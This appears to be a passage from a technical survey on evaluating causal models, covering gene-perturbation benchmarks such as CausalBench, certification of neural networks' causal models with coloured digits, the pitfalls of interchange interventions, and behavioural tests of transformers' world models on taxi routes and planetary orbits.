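If researchers can intervene on the real system, they can compare its response with the model's prediction and don't need the true graph. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, recommend this approach. One of their measures is total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ_o | P(O = o | do(T = t)) − P̂(O = o | do(T = t)) |

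P is the measured distribution of the outcome O after setting T, and P̂ is the predicted distribution. In the example, the graph with A→B reversed has a distance of 0.40 for the effect of A on B and 0.32 for the effect of A on C. Unlike the counts above, this measure distinguishes large errors from small ones.

| Measure | True graph | Measured interventions | Numerical predictions from the model |
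|---|---|---|---|
| Structural Hamming distance | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Structural intervention distance and adjustment identification distance | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Total variation distance | Not required | Required | Required |

Gentzel and colleagues measured the effects of interventions on software. For example, they ran the same queries on a Postgres database under every combination of certain settings, which gave them the true effect of each setting. They then kept only one run per query, chosen according to features of the query, much as an administrator might choose settings. The resulting data looked observational, and three algorithms learned graphs from it. GES had the best overall accuracy. On Postgres, the algorithms ranked differently when the data was instead simulated from a graph fitted to the same system.

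In a separate simulation, they used all three measures to score the graphs that GES learned. Hamming distance was strongly correlated with intervention distance. Hamming distance and total variation distance were only weakly related, and many graphs did well on one and badly on the other.

Their survey shows that researchers rarely tested predicted effects at the time. Of 111 papers on causal modeling from 2014 to 2018, 91 included an evaluation. Fifty used structural measures, which in the survey's classification include the intervention distance, and 42 of those used no other kind. Only 13 papers scored predictions about interventions, six of them on real data. Of the 61 papers with real data, 16 relied on visual inspection alone. Tests of predicted effects seem to have remained rare, at least in the studies of the protein data that Brouillard and colleagues reviewed in 2024.

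### Hundreds of suppressed genes

The largest public test of this kind is *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022), which researchers at the drug company GSK developed with academic colleagues. Its data come from experiments on two human cell lines. In most of the cells, a technique called CRISPRi had suppressed one chosen gene, and the rest served as controls.

| Cell line | Cells | Control cells | Genes suppressed | Average cells per suppressed gene |
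|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 | 244 |
| RPE1 | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 | 395 |

They kept only interventions with a strong effect, meaning those that changed the activity of at least 50 genes. They set aside 20% of the cells for testing and split the data so that every suppressed gene appears in both parts. An algorithm that uses the interventional data is therefore tested on new cells, but with interventions that are already in its training data.

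The main evaluation uses two scores. The first compares, for each arrow A→B in the learned graph, the activity of B in cells where A is suppressed and in control cells. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The score is the mean distance over all arrows, and higher is better.

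The second score, the false omission rate, covers effects that the graph leaves out. For random pairs of genes with no path from A to B in the graph, it is the share in which a statistical test detects a shift in B's expression when A is suppressed. Even a graph that omits nothing will score about 5%, because the test wrongly detects a shift in 5% of unaffected pairs.

If the test made no errors, the scores in the A→B→C example would be as follows. The shift here is the change in the probability of a 1 after setting the first variable to 1.

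| Learned graph | Hamming distance | Intervention distance | Mean shift along arrows | Pairs without a path that shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 of 3 |
| A→C added | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 of 3 |
| A→B reversed | 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 of 4 |
| A→B removed | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 of 5 |

The two scores heavily penalize the reversed arrow without using the true graph, which no score on observational data could do. They barely penalize the false arrow A→C. Researchers need both scores because a graph with only a few strong arrows gets a high mean shift while omitting most effects.

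### Whether interventional data helped

In theory, interventional data should make a graph more accurate, since they can settle directions that observational data leave open. The first version of the benchmark found no such advantage. This table compares some of the learned graphs with databases of known interactions between genes and proteins:

| Method | Uses interventions | K562 precision | K562 recall | RPE1 precision | RPE1 recall |
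|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | No | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Sorting by variance | No | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| GES | No | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Random graph | No | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

GIES extends GES by also using interventions, yet its precision was lower than that of GES on both cell lines. On the two scores based on shifts, the top method for K562 was GRNBoost, which looks for genes whose activity predicts that of another gene and is not based on a causal theory. The top method for RPE1 was sorting by variance, the baseline that had exposed the faults of simulated data.

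One reason is that several methods could not handle so many genes. Chevalley and colleagues ran GES and GIES on separate groups of 30 genes and DCDI-G on groups of 50, then merged the results. With 622 genes in groups of 30, only about 5% of all pairs fall within the same group, so GES and GIES could never connect the other 95%. Each run also left out any common causes outside its group.

The databases are also a poor test of what interventions add. Their links have no direction here, so the score doesn't depend on whether a method gets the direction of an arrow right. Some links come from text mining or from genes that are only known to be active together. Others join proteins in the same complex, which need not regulate each other. Another set of networks records where regulatory proteins bind to DNA, which is closer to what an arrow between genes should mean. On the K562 data, no method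 had a precision above 0.01 against this kind of network, and a random graph also had 0.01.

The researchers then organized a public contest, described in *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2025), for methods that make better use of the interventions. The updated benchmark, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025), reports that the contest methods took the top places in the ranking based on shifts, even when they trained on only a quarter of the interventions. Unlike the older interventional methods, they beat the observational ones.

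### A winner that does not separate causes from indirect causes

Mean Difference, one of the two best methods in the updated benchmark, calculates how much suppressing each gene changes the average activity of every other gene, then draws arrows for the 1,000 or 5,000 largest changes. The benchmark measures the shift along those arrows in other cells from the same experiment. Mean Difference does well because it selects gene pairs by almost the same quantity that the benchmark scores. It resembles a lookup table of past experiments, so its success shows that the shifts are repeatable but doesn't show that the arrows form the right graph.

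Its strong result with a quarter of the interventions is harder to interpret. The mean shift covers only the arrows that a method draws, so a method can confine its arrows to genes whose suppression it has already seen. It can then score well without making correct predictions for the other three quarters.

On the chain A→B→C, suppressing A changes both B and C, so Mean Difference would draw the false arrow A→C as well as the two true ones. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish direct from indirect effects, but they expect direct effects to be stronger. This is often true, but not when effects grow along the chain. Suppose each unit decrease in A lowers B by two units, and each unit decrease in B lowers C by two. Lowering A by one unit then lowers C by four. If each intervention lowers its target by one unit, the true graph has a mean shift of 2, and a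 graph containing only the false arrow A→C has a mean shift of 4.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested Mean Difference and several causal methods on simulated genes, where they knew the true graph. In a network of ten genes without measurement noise, the scores were as follows (F0.5 combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight):

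| Method | Uses interventions | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Yes | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Yes | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Yes | 0.80 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | No | 0.53 |

As theory predicts, every method that uses interventions did better than the one that does not. Mean Difference produced false arrows where the real effect was indirect. But when Sprengel and Velten used 40 genes and added noise typical of single-cell measurements, AVICI and DCDI became much less accurate and Mean Difference did best.

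They then used real data from melanoma cells in which researchers had disabled one gene at a time. Besides the mean shift, they checked whether the genes that respond to disabling a gene are its descendants in the graph, meaning all the genes reachable from it by following arrows. This matches what a graph implies better than checking only direct arrows, because in A→B→C a change in A should affect C too. Mean Difference again had the highest scores, and many of the other methods scored close to a random graph.

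The learned graphs also had little in common. With all 221 genes, no two methods' graphs shared more than 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either one. Two graphs of similar size with so little overlap can't both be mostly right. Sprengel and Velten write that their measures for real data cannot prove that a graph is accurate, and they advise biologists to interpret the graphs cautiously.

An experiment could separate A→C from A→B→C by suppressing A in cells where B is held constant. If C still responds, A affects C by some route that bypasses B. Each CausalBench cell has only one suppressed gene, so the data don't include this test. In principle, an algorithm could instead check whether A still predicts C among cells with the same B activity. But if B is measured noisily, cells with the same measured value will differ in their true B activity, and A will still predict C even when its whole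 effect passes through B.

### Side effects that repeat in the test cells

CRISPRi can also suppress a gene other than its target, such as a neighbor that starts close by on the DNA. Suppose an attempt to suppress A also suppresses D, and D affects C. C's expression will then change, and a method may draw A→C although A has no influence on C. The imprecise drugs in the protein study create the same problem.

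Testing on new cells does not reveal the mistake, because the side effect occurs in both the training and test cells. The benchmark's quality checks don't reveal it either, because they confirm that the activity of A fell, where the data include that measurement, but not that A was the only direct target. A better control is to suppress A again with a CRISPRi guide that binds at a different site. If C responds to both guides, a side effect is a less likely explanation, because the second guide would probably have different side effects.

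Even a perfectly targeted intervention can change the expression of many genes. If a cell needs gene A to survive, suppressing A may trigger a general stress response. A graph with an arrow from A to each affected gene would predict these changes correctly but show little about how the cell regulates those genes.

### Predicting interventions that the model has not seen

A harder test is to leave some interventions out of the training data and predict their effects. PACER, the May 2026 method that did well on the protein data, has passed such a test. It learns an order of the variables together with the probability of each arrow, so every graph it considers is free of loops. This makes PACER fast enough for thousands of genes.

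Viñas Torné and colleagues first ran it on CausalBench. One version assumes linear effects, which allows an exact calculation. They also tried allowing outgoing arrows only from transcription factors, which are proteins that control gene activity.

| Method | RPE1 mean shift | RPE1 false omissions | K562 mean shift | K562 false omissions | K562 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS (linear) | 0.164 | 15.4% | 0.164 | 19.2% | 361 |
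| Sorting by variance | 0.157 | 11.0% | 0.161 | 17.2% | 5 |
| DCDI-G | 0.194 | 14.2% | 0.183 | 18.4% | 346 |
| PACER (default) | 0.167 | 13.4% | 0.150 | 18.8% | 3 |
| PACER (linear, transcription factors only) | 0.213 | 14.8% | 0.183 | 19.0% | 1 |

The last version has the highest mean shift of the methods tested on RPE1 and about matches DCDI-G on K562, in a tiny fraction of the time. Its false omission rates are less impressive. Linear NOTEARS found so few interactions in the original benchmark that its recall rounded to zero, so its false omission rates here are probably close to those of an empty graph. PACER's are only slightly lower, so its arrows point to strong effects but the graph leaves out most of the others. Sorting by variance has the lowest rate on both cell lines. The comparison also omits Mean Difference and the other top contest methods, so it doesn't show how PACER compares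 with the best results on this benchmark.

Allowing only transcription factors to have outgoing arrows raised the mean shift in three of four comparisons. Viñas Torné and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of biological knowledge. The increase could also occur if suppressing transcription factors has unusually large effects, because any set of arrows starting from them would then have a higher mean shift.

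The test on unseen interventions used the same melanoma experiment that Sprengel and Velten used, with nearly 1,000 genes, 248 interventions and cells grown under three conditions. The models had to predict measurements for interventions absent from training. PACER had lower errors under all three conditions than DCDFG (a related method for large graphs) and two versions of NOTEARS.

One of the two measures was likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed cells. For a loop-free graph, this is a product with one factor per gene, and each factor predicts that gene from its parents in the graph. In the coin example, suppose the test data come from setting A to 1, so that B is 1 in 90% of cases. The true graph predicts B from A and gives B = 1 a probability of 0.9. The graph with A→B reversed predicts B without using A and gives B = 1 a probability of 0.5, so its likelihood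 is lower. Unseen interventions can therefore reveal a reversed arrow that observational data can't. With enough data, adding the false arrow A→C would again not lower the likelihood.

This is still easier than predicting the whole response from the intervention alone. To predict C, the model receives the value of B measured in the same cell after the intervention has changed it, so it doesn't have to predict how a change in A would spread through the network.

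The test also compared PACER only with other methods that learn graphs. A predictor without a graph, even a simple one, might do just as well. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven outperformed them.

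Accurate predictions from a model without a causal graph can even improve a graph's score. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a neural network that predicts the results of experiments nobody has run. When the researchers added these predictions to the real data, the best methods from the CausalBench contest had significantly lower false omission rates. But *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, by Alwani and Wang, reports that four other predictive models exaggerated the effects and made the recovered networks worse.

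One could measure how much PACER's accuracy depends on its arrows by shuffling the gene names on its graph, refitting the numerical part of the model and repeating the test on unseen interventions. If the errors hardly changed, the accuracy would not come from the arrows. One could also reverse some arrows without changing the graph's Markov equivalence class to see whether their directions matter.

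## Coloured digits: choosing interventions that separate rival models

A causal graph can also describe what happens inside a neural network. The nodes stand for intermediate results that the network might compute, and the arrows show which results depend on which. Researchers can test whether a network uses such a graph much more thoroughly than they can test a graph of genes, because they can record every internal value, overwrite any of them and run the same input again. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only computing power limits such experiments.

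### Copying a state from one run into another

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a puzzle with two pairs of pictures. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if only one matches. An obvious graph for this has one node for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and an arrow from each to the answer.

The graph is a causal abstraction of a network if each node corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part has the effect the graph implies. In the usual test, called an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two inputs, take the part that supposedly corresponds to a node, copy its value from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue.

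Suppose only the first pair matches in one input and only the second pair matches in another, so the answer to both is no. If the graph is right, copying the state for "second pair matches" from the second run into the first should change the answer to yes, because the network would then proceed as if both pairs matched. Neither run answered yes by itself, so that answer can't have been copied along with the state.

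We can apply the test to two networks, the second adapted from an example by Geiger and colleagues. In network X, unit 1 is 1 if the first pair matches, unit 2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output compares the two units. In network Y, unit 1 is the same, but nothing uses it. Unit 2 contains the final answer, which the output copies.

| | X: units 1 and 2 | X: answer | Y: units 1 and 2 | Y: answer |
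|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 0 | No | 1, 0 | No |
| Second input | 0, 1 | No | 0, 0 | No |
| First input, with unit 2 from the second | 1, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 | No |

Both networks solve every puzzle, but Y fails the test. Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the output the graph predicts.

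### Digits whose ink follows their size

Testing one graph this way doesn't show whether a different graph would also have passed. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start from a set of rival models and choose interventions that separate them.

Each of their images contains three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more and small otherwise. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large one selects the right, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is large. The ink ranges from green (hue 0) to red (hue 1). In the observed images, small digits have a hue of at most 0.25 and large digits a hue of at least 0.75. A network can therefore get every label right from the digits' shapes or from their hues alone.

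The researchers trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 of these images. They then edited one digit at a time, changing its hue or swapping it for a digit of the other size, and compared the networks' answers with labels based on shape. They also trained networks on data in which some digits had a random hue.

| Training images | Error on new images, hue always follows size | Error on edits, hue always follows size | Error on edits, 1% random hues | Error on edits, 10% random hues |
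|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 0.0% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

When hue always followed size, the networks soon made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their error on edited images stayed at about 26%. Labels based only on hue differ from labels based on shape on 26.6% of these edits, so Khanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the hue rule. By far the most likely explanation is that the networks disagreed with the shape labels on the same edits as the hue rule, though the similar rates don't prove this. Calling these answers errors is a little unfair, since nothing in the training data favoured shape.

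Giving one training digit in ten a random hue greatly reduced the error on edits, to 3.2%, but raised the error on new images from zero to 0.4%. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy on new images of the same kind as their training data would pick the one that ignores shape.

### Why more images do not help

A theorem in the paper puts a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from observation:

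worst-case error ≥ ½ × largest disagreement between two models that fit the data

The worst case here is over all the models that fit, any of which might be the true one. If the shape rule and the hue rule both fit every image that can occur, a learner receives the same images whichever rule is true, so it makes the same predictions. On every edit where the rules disagree, its prediction is wrong under one of them. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least 26.6%, so at least one of them is 13.3% or more.

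More images of the same kind can't separate the two rules, just as a larger sample of the same kind can't separate Markov equivalent graphs. The data must include a combination of size and hue on which the rules disagree. A large green digit never appears when hue always follows size, but one eventually does when some hues are random, and then the two rules no longer both fit.

The theorem does not imply that every learner will choose the wrong rule. A learner that happened to favor shapes would make no mistakes if the shape rule were true. But nothing in its data would justify that preference, and it would do badly if the hue rule were true.

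### Three candidates by hand

The method that Khanzadeh and colleagues propose, interventional separation selection, works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate model that fits the observed data.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two of them make different predictions.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

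The cost measures how far an intervention departs from the observed case, and the paper calls the limit the radius.

A simpler version of the experiment uses only pure red and pure green ink, and every change to a digit costs 1. Suppose the observed image has a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right, and the network answers 1. Take three candidates. The first uses the shape of every digit, and the second uses the ink of every digit. The third, "mixed", uses the ink of the pointer and the right digit but the shape of the left digit. They predict the following answers:

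| Edit | Cost | Shape | Ink | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make the left digit red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the left digit for a large green one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make the right digit green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the right digit for a small red one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Make the pointer green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the pointer for a small red digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
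| Make the pointer green and the left digit red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a radius of 1, the method would skip the two edits to the left digit, because all three candidates predict the same output for them. It might make the right digit green instead. If the network outputs 0, that rules out the shape candidate. The ink and mixed candidates remain, but they predict the same output for every edit within the radius, so the method stops.

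We now know how the network would respond to all six single edits after trying only one. We still do not know whether it uses the ink or the shape of the left digit, so one part of the causal graph is undecided. Finding out requires raising the radius to 2, so that an edit can both change the pointer to select the left digit and change the left digit itself. If the network answers 1 to the last edit in the table, mixed is also ruled out and only ink remains.

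### What the certificate guarantees

When the method stops, every remaining candidate is guaranteed to predict the real system's response to every allowed intervention within the radius. The method never discards the true model, because that model always predicts the observed results. It stops only when no allowed intervention within the radius separates any two remaining candidates, so none can separate a remaining candidate from the true model. Checking this condition doesn't require knowing which candidate is the true model.

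Compared with the tests in the previous sections, this guarantee is unusual because it covers interventions that nobody has run. Correctly predicting a few unseen gene experiments makes it more likely that a model will predict others correctly, whereas the conclusion here is certain, provided that the true model was among the candidates.

The two-ink version has 64 candidates, since the network might classify each of the three digits in any of four ways: by shape, by ink, as large only if both indicate it, or as large if either does. Each intervention removes at least one candidate, so 63 would always be enough. A yes-or-no answer can at best guarantee to halve the candidates, so telling 64 apart takes at least six interventions in the worst case. With a radius of 2, the method never needed more than six.

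It also made few changes to the digits, altering 8.6 variables in total on average, compared with 25.9 for random edits with the same stopping rule. Someone who already knew the true model and only had to rule out its rivals would have needed 7.0. Any method must change at least as many variables as it takes to separate the true model from the rival within the radius that is hardest to distinguish from it, as with ink and mixed above. Finding the smallest intervention that does this can take impractically long in large models, but limiting how many variables may change at once makes an exhaustive search feasible.

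With continuous hues there are infinitely many candidates, because a network's internal response could vary with hue in any number of ways. The method then treats two predictions as the same if their output probabilities differ by at most 0.05. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on 18 networks, with ten images each. Unlike the ordinary networks in the table of errors, each of these processed the three digits separately and had one unit per digit, so the researchers knew which unit corresponded to which node in the graph.

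In the 15 networks that the candidates were designed to describe, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify the response to about 212 possible edits. These certificates have a radius of 0.5, so they cover only recolouring. Recolouring a digit counts as a distance equal to the change in its hue, and swapping it counts as a distance of 1. With a radius of 1, which allows a swap, the method needed an average of 37.6 edits to certify the response to about 757 possible ones.

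The researchers checked every certificate by running all the edits it covered. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and for these every certificate was correct across 1,728 runs that varied the radius, the type of intervention and the way of choosing edits. For the other 4%, an individual digit's handwriting produced an unusual response that the candidates were too narrow to include, and 12% of the certificates were wrong.

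### A unit that the network ignores

The other three networks deliberately violate the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. Every candidate assumes that something depends on the pointer's unit. Each of these networks has that unit, as the graph requires, but nothing depends on it, because the network chooses between the left and right digits using a separate reading of the pointer's image.

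When the researchers only edited images, all the certificates for these networks were correct, because the candidates could still describe how the answers depend on the image. The researchers then also allowed interventions inside the network, setting the pointer's unit to a chosen value. With a radius of 1, 97% of the certificates were wrong, and nothing in the procedure indicated a problem. The method tests only interventions for which the candidates predict different results. All the candidates predicted that changing the pointer's unit would switch the selected digit, so the method never tested that prediction.

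In the two-ink version, the ignored unit gives the correct size for 99.0% of the digits whose ink doesn't match their size. Checking a unit against labelled images would reveal a mislabelled concept, but it would find almost nothing wrong with this one.

Random checks can catch such mistakes. After the method stopped, the researchers ran up to 20 random interventions from within the radius and compared the results with the survivors' predictions. These checks refuted 69% of the wrong certificates. If a certificate is wrong for 5% of interventions, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding a mistake, and about 60 checks are needed for a 95% chance.

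Choosing interventions at random from the start exposed the faulty assumption more often, in 97% of runs with a radius of 1. But it needed about three times as many interventions on these networks and far more on the others. A sensible compromise is to use the efficient method first and reserve some interventions for random checks, especially of predictions that all the candidates share.

Most of the study's other limits come from its simplified setting. The researchers specified in advance which variables could affect which, and restricted the hues to a grid so that they could test every combination. They also gave each node its own unit. In ordinary networks, an intermediate result is usually spread over many units, and each unit contributes to several results. To run interchange interventions on such a network, researchers must first work out which pattern of activity corresponds to which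 node.

### When the mapping does the work

Researchers usually learn this correspondence from data. They choose a type of reversible mapping from the activity of many units to new coordinates. An optimizer then adjusts the mapping until swapping one coordinate between runs changes the output as the graph predicts. For example, in a network trained on the picture puzzle, earlier work by Geiger and others found no groups of units that matched the graph, but a rotation, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the units, was enough to reveal a match.

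The danger is that the optimizer searches for a mapping that passes the test, and it could find one even for network Y. Network Y failed because its second unit contains the finished answer instead of whether the second pair matches. But we can define a new coordinate that is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they differ. For the first input the units are 1 and 0, so the coordinate is 0. For the second input they are 0 and 0, so it is 1. Copying that 1 into the first run while unit 1 stays at 1 requires unit 2 to become 1 as well. The network then answers yes, as the graph predicts.

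Network Y now passes every such test, although its output still only repeats unit 2. The comparison between the pairs happens in the mapping, outside the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If any reversible mapping is allowed, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different internal states, that for each output every layer has a state that can produce it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. Since each input has its own state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can in effect identify the input and put the network into whatever state gives the required output.

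The experiments went further than the theorem, because the mappings also worked on networks that could not solve the task. On the picture puzzle, flexible mappings reached more than 80% interchange accuracy with untrained networks that had random weights. The researchers also tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Anna and Ben go to a bar and Ben gives a mango to someone, and the model has to continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models of every size tested.

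Untrained networks serve here as a negative control. If they pass as often as trained ones, passing says almost nothing about what training produced.

### Replies, and a problem with simple mappings too

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that network Y implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the mapping gives complete control over the network in the graph's terms. But they deny that every such match explains how a network works. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work with arrows that point up or down. A mapping tailored to the original pictures gives no reason to expect this.

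The experiments themselves give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues learned a mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, and they describe the one in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But testing on new examples is not enough if they closely resemble the old ones, because the flexible mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained networks.

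Another response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the language-model experiment, such mappings came close to a perfect match only once the largest model tested was fully trained, as one would hope if they reveal something the model has learned. But there is no general reason why a network must store its intermediate results so simply, and some evidently do not. This restriction could therefore lead us to reject a correct graph.

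It can also accept a wrong one. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found mappings only slightly more flexible than a rotation that passed the test for the wrong reasons. One example is addition. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens and get 91. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carrying. If a language model has an internal "carry" variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

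They learned a mapping for Llama 3.1 8B that did this reliably, then deleted the part of the model's internal state that the mapping used. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. The model could evidently add without this supposed carry variable. Language models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

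This happened because the mapping had joined two unrelated directions in the model's internal state. One direction separates sums that require carrying from those that don't, and moving along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. Normally the first direction has no influence on the second, but the mapping links them, so swapping one changes the other. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a link is possible whenever the groups are far enough apart along the first direction and the second reliably controls the output. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

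To show how little a pass can mean, they also tested a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the man is", "the woman are"). A mapping of the same type still made Pythia-1b, a small language model, appear to follow this rule under interchange interventions.

An absurd rule like this is a useful control for any graph of a network's internal computation. If the same type of mapping fits the absurd rule as well as the proposed one, its fit to the proposed rule is weak evidence that the network follows that rule. Researchers can also delete the relevant part of the network's state to test whether the network depends on it, and use new kinds of input to test whether the match extends beyond the examples used to find it.

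The choice of mapping also limits what interventional separation selection could do in an ordinary network, where each candidate would be a graph paired with a mapping. If every reversible mapping were allowed, swaps inside the network could not eliminate any graph that gives the right outputs, because some mapping would always make the graph fit the swap results. Edits to the images could still eliminate graphs. For example, if a network answers 0 when someone turns the selected 9 green, it does not follow the shape rule under any mapping of its units.

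## Taxi routes and planning agents: what behaviour reveals about a world model

Many AI systems have no causal graph to inspect, and their internal states are hard to interpret. Researchers can still study how such a system behaves when something changes and ask what this implies about its model of the world. Experiments with taxi routes and planetary orbits show that a network can predict very accurately without a coherent model. But two theorems show that an agent must have learned such a model if it copes well enough with enough different changes or goals.

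### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) on directions for taxi rides. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". The researchers used a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets to generate three sets of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. The training data did not include the map itself.

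On new trips, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes used only real streets. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Nearly 100% of the networks' preferred next moves along the test routes were legal.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players could keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random ignores the board, yet its next move would be legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

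Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination. On a regular grid, for example, "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same place. Distinction tests whether the network tells apart routes that end in different situations. Two corners may both allow a move north while only one allows two moves north, so the network has to get whole sequences right, not just the next move.

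| Training routes | Intersection recoverable from internal state | Same situation treated alike | Distinctions drawn that are real | Real distinctions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The last column is a slightly unfair test of the first two networks. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to legal moves that lead the wrong way, so it would miss many real distinctions even if it had learned the whole map. The network trained on random walks had seen all kinds of legal moves, but it still treated identical situations differently half the time.

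The researchers also drew the map that this network's routes implied. Their program kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route required one. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the network's strange map.

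### Forced detours

A driver with a good map can recover from a wrong turn. To test this, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one, always leaving a possible way to the destination. The table shows how often the whole route was valid:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
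| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

At the 1% detour rate, a route of 40 moves would include at least one detour about a third of the time. The network trained on shortest routes failed on about that share of trips, so a single detour may often have been enough to make it fail.

The network trained on random walks did far better, although its routes had produced the impossible map, so its faults evidently mattered less for rerouting than the map suggests. Random walks resemble experimental data in that they contain the results of moves no sensible driver would make. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello, where a network trained on artificial games coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

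Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both only 21% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this result is mainly an early example of a model scoring well on a task while reasoning inconsistently.

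*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) returned to the Manhattan test with new networks. Adding layers improved performance substantially, but widening them hardly helped. The paper also changed the test trips so that they did not require longer planning than the training routes. A network that fails to plan a very long trip may produce impossible moves even if its map is sound, and this could explain some of the errors in the 2024 map.

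### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

The taxi measures test a network on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what a network learns from a few examples of a new task. A network with a good model of planetary motion should need only a few examples to work out the forces on the planets.

The predictions of a 109-million-parameter transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions. When predicting one step ahead, the model had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

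The researchers then trained copies of this network on 100 small artificial data sets, in which the answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that reasoned from these quantities should have given similar answers for similar states, but the copies often gave different ones. They also often gave similar answers for very different states.

They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two masses a distance r apart. A program then searched for a short formula that fitted the network's predictions. It produced five different formulas for five samples, all wrong, and three left out distance. When a simple predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

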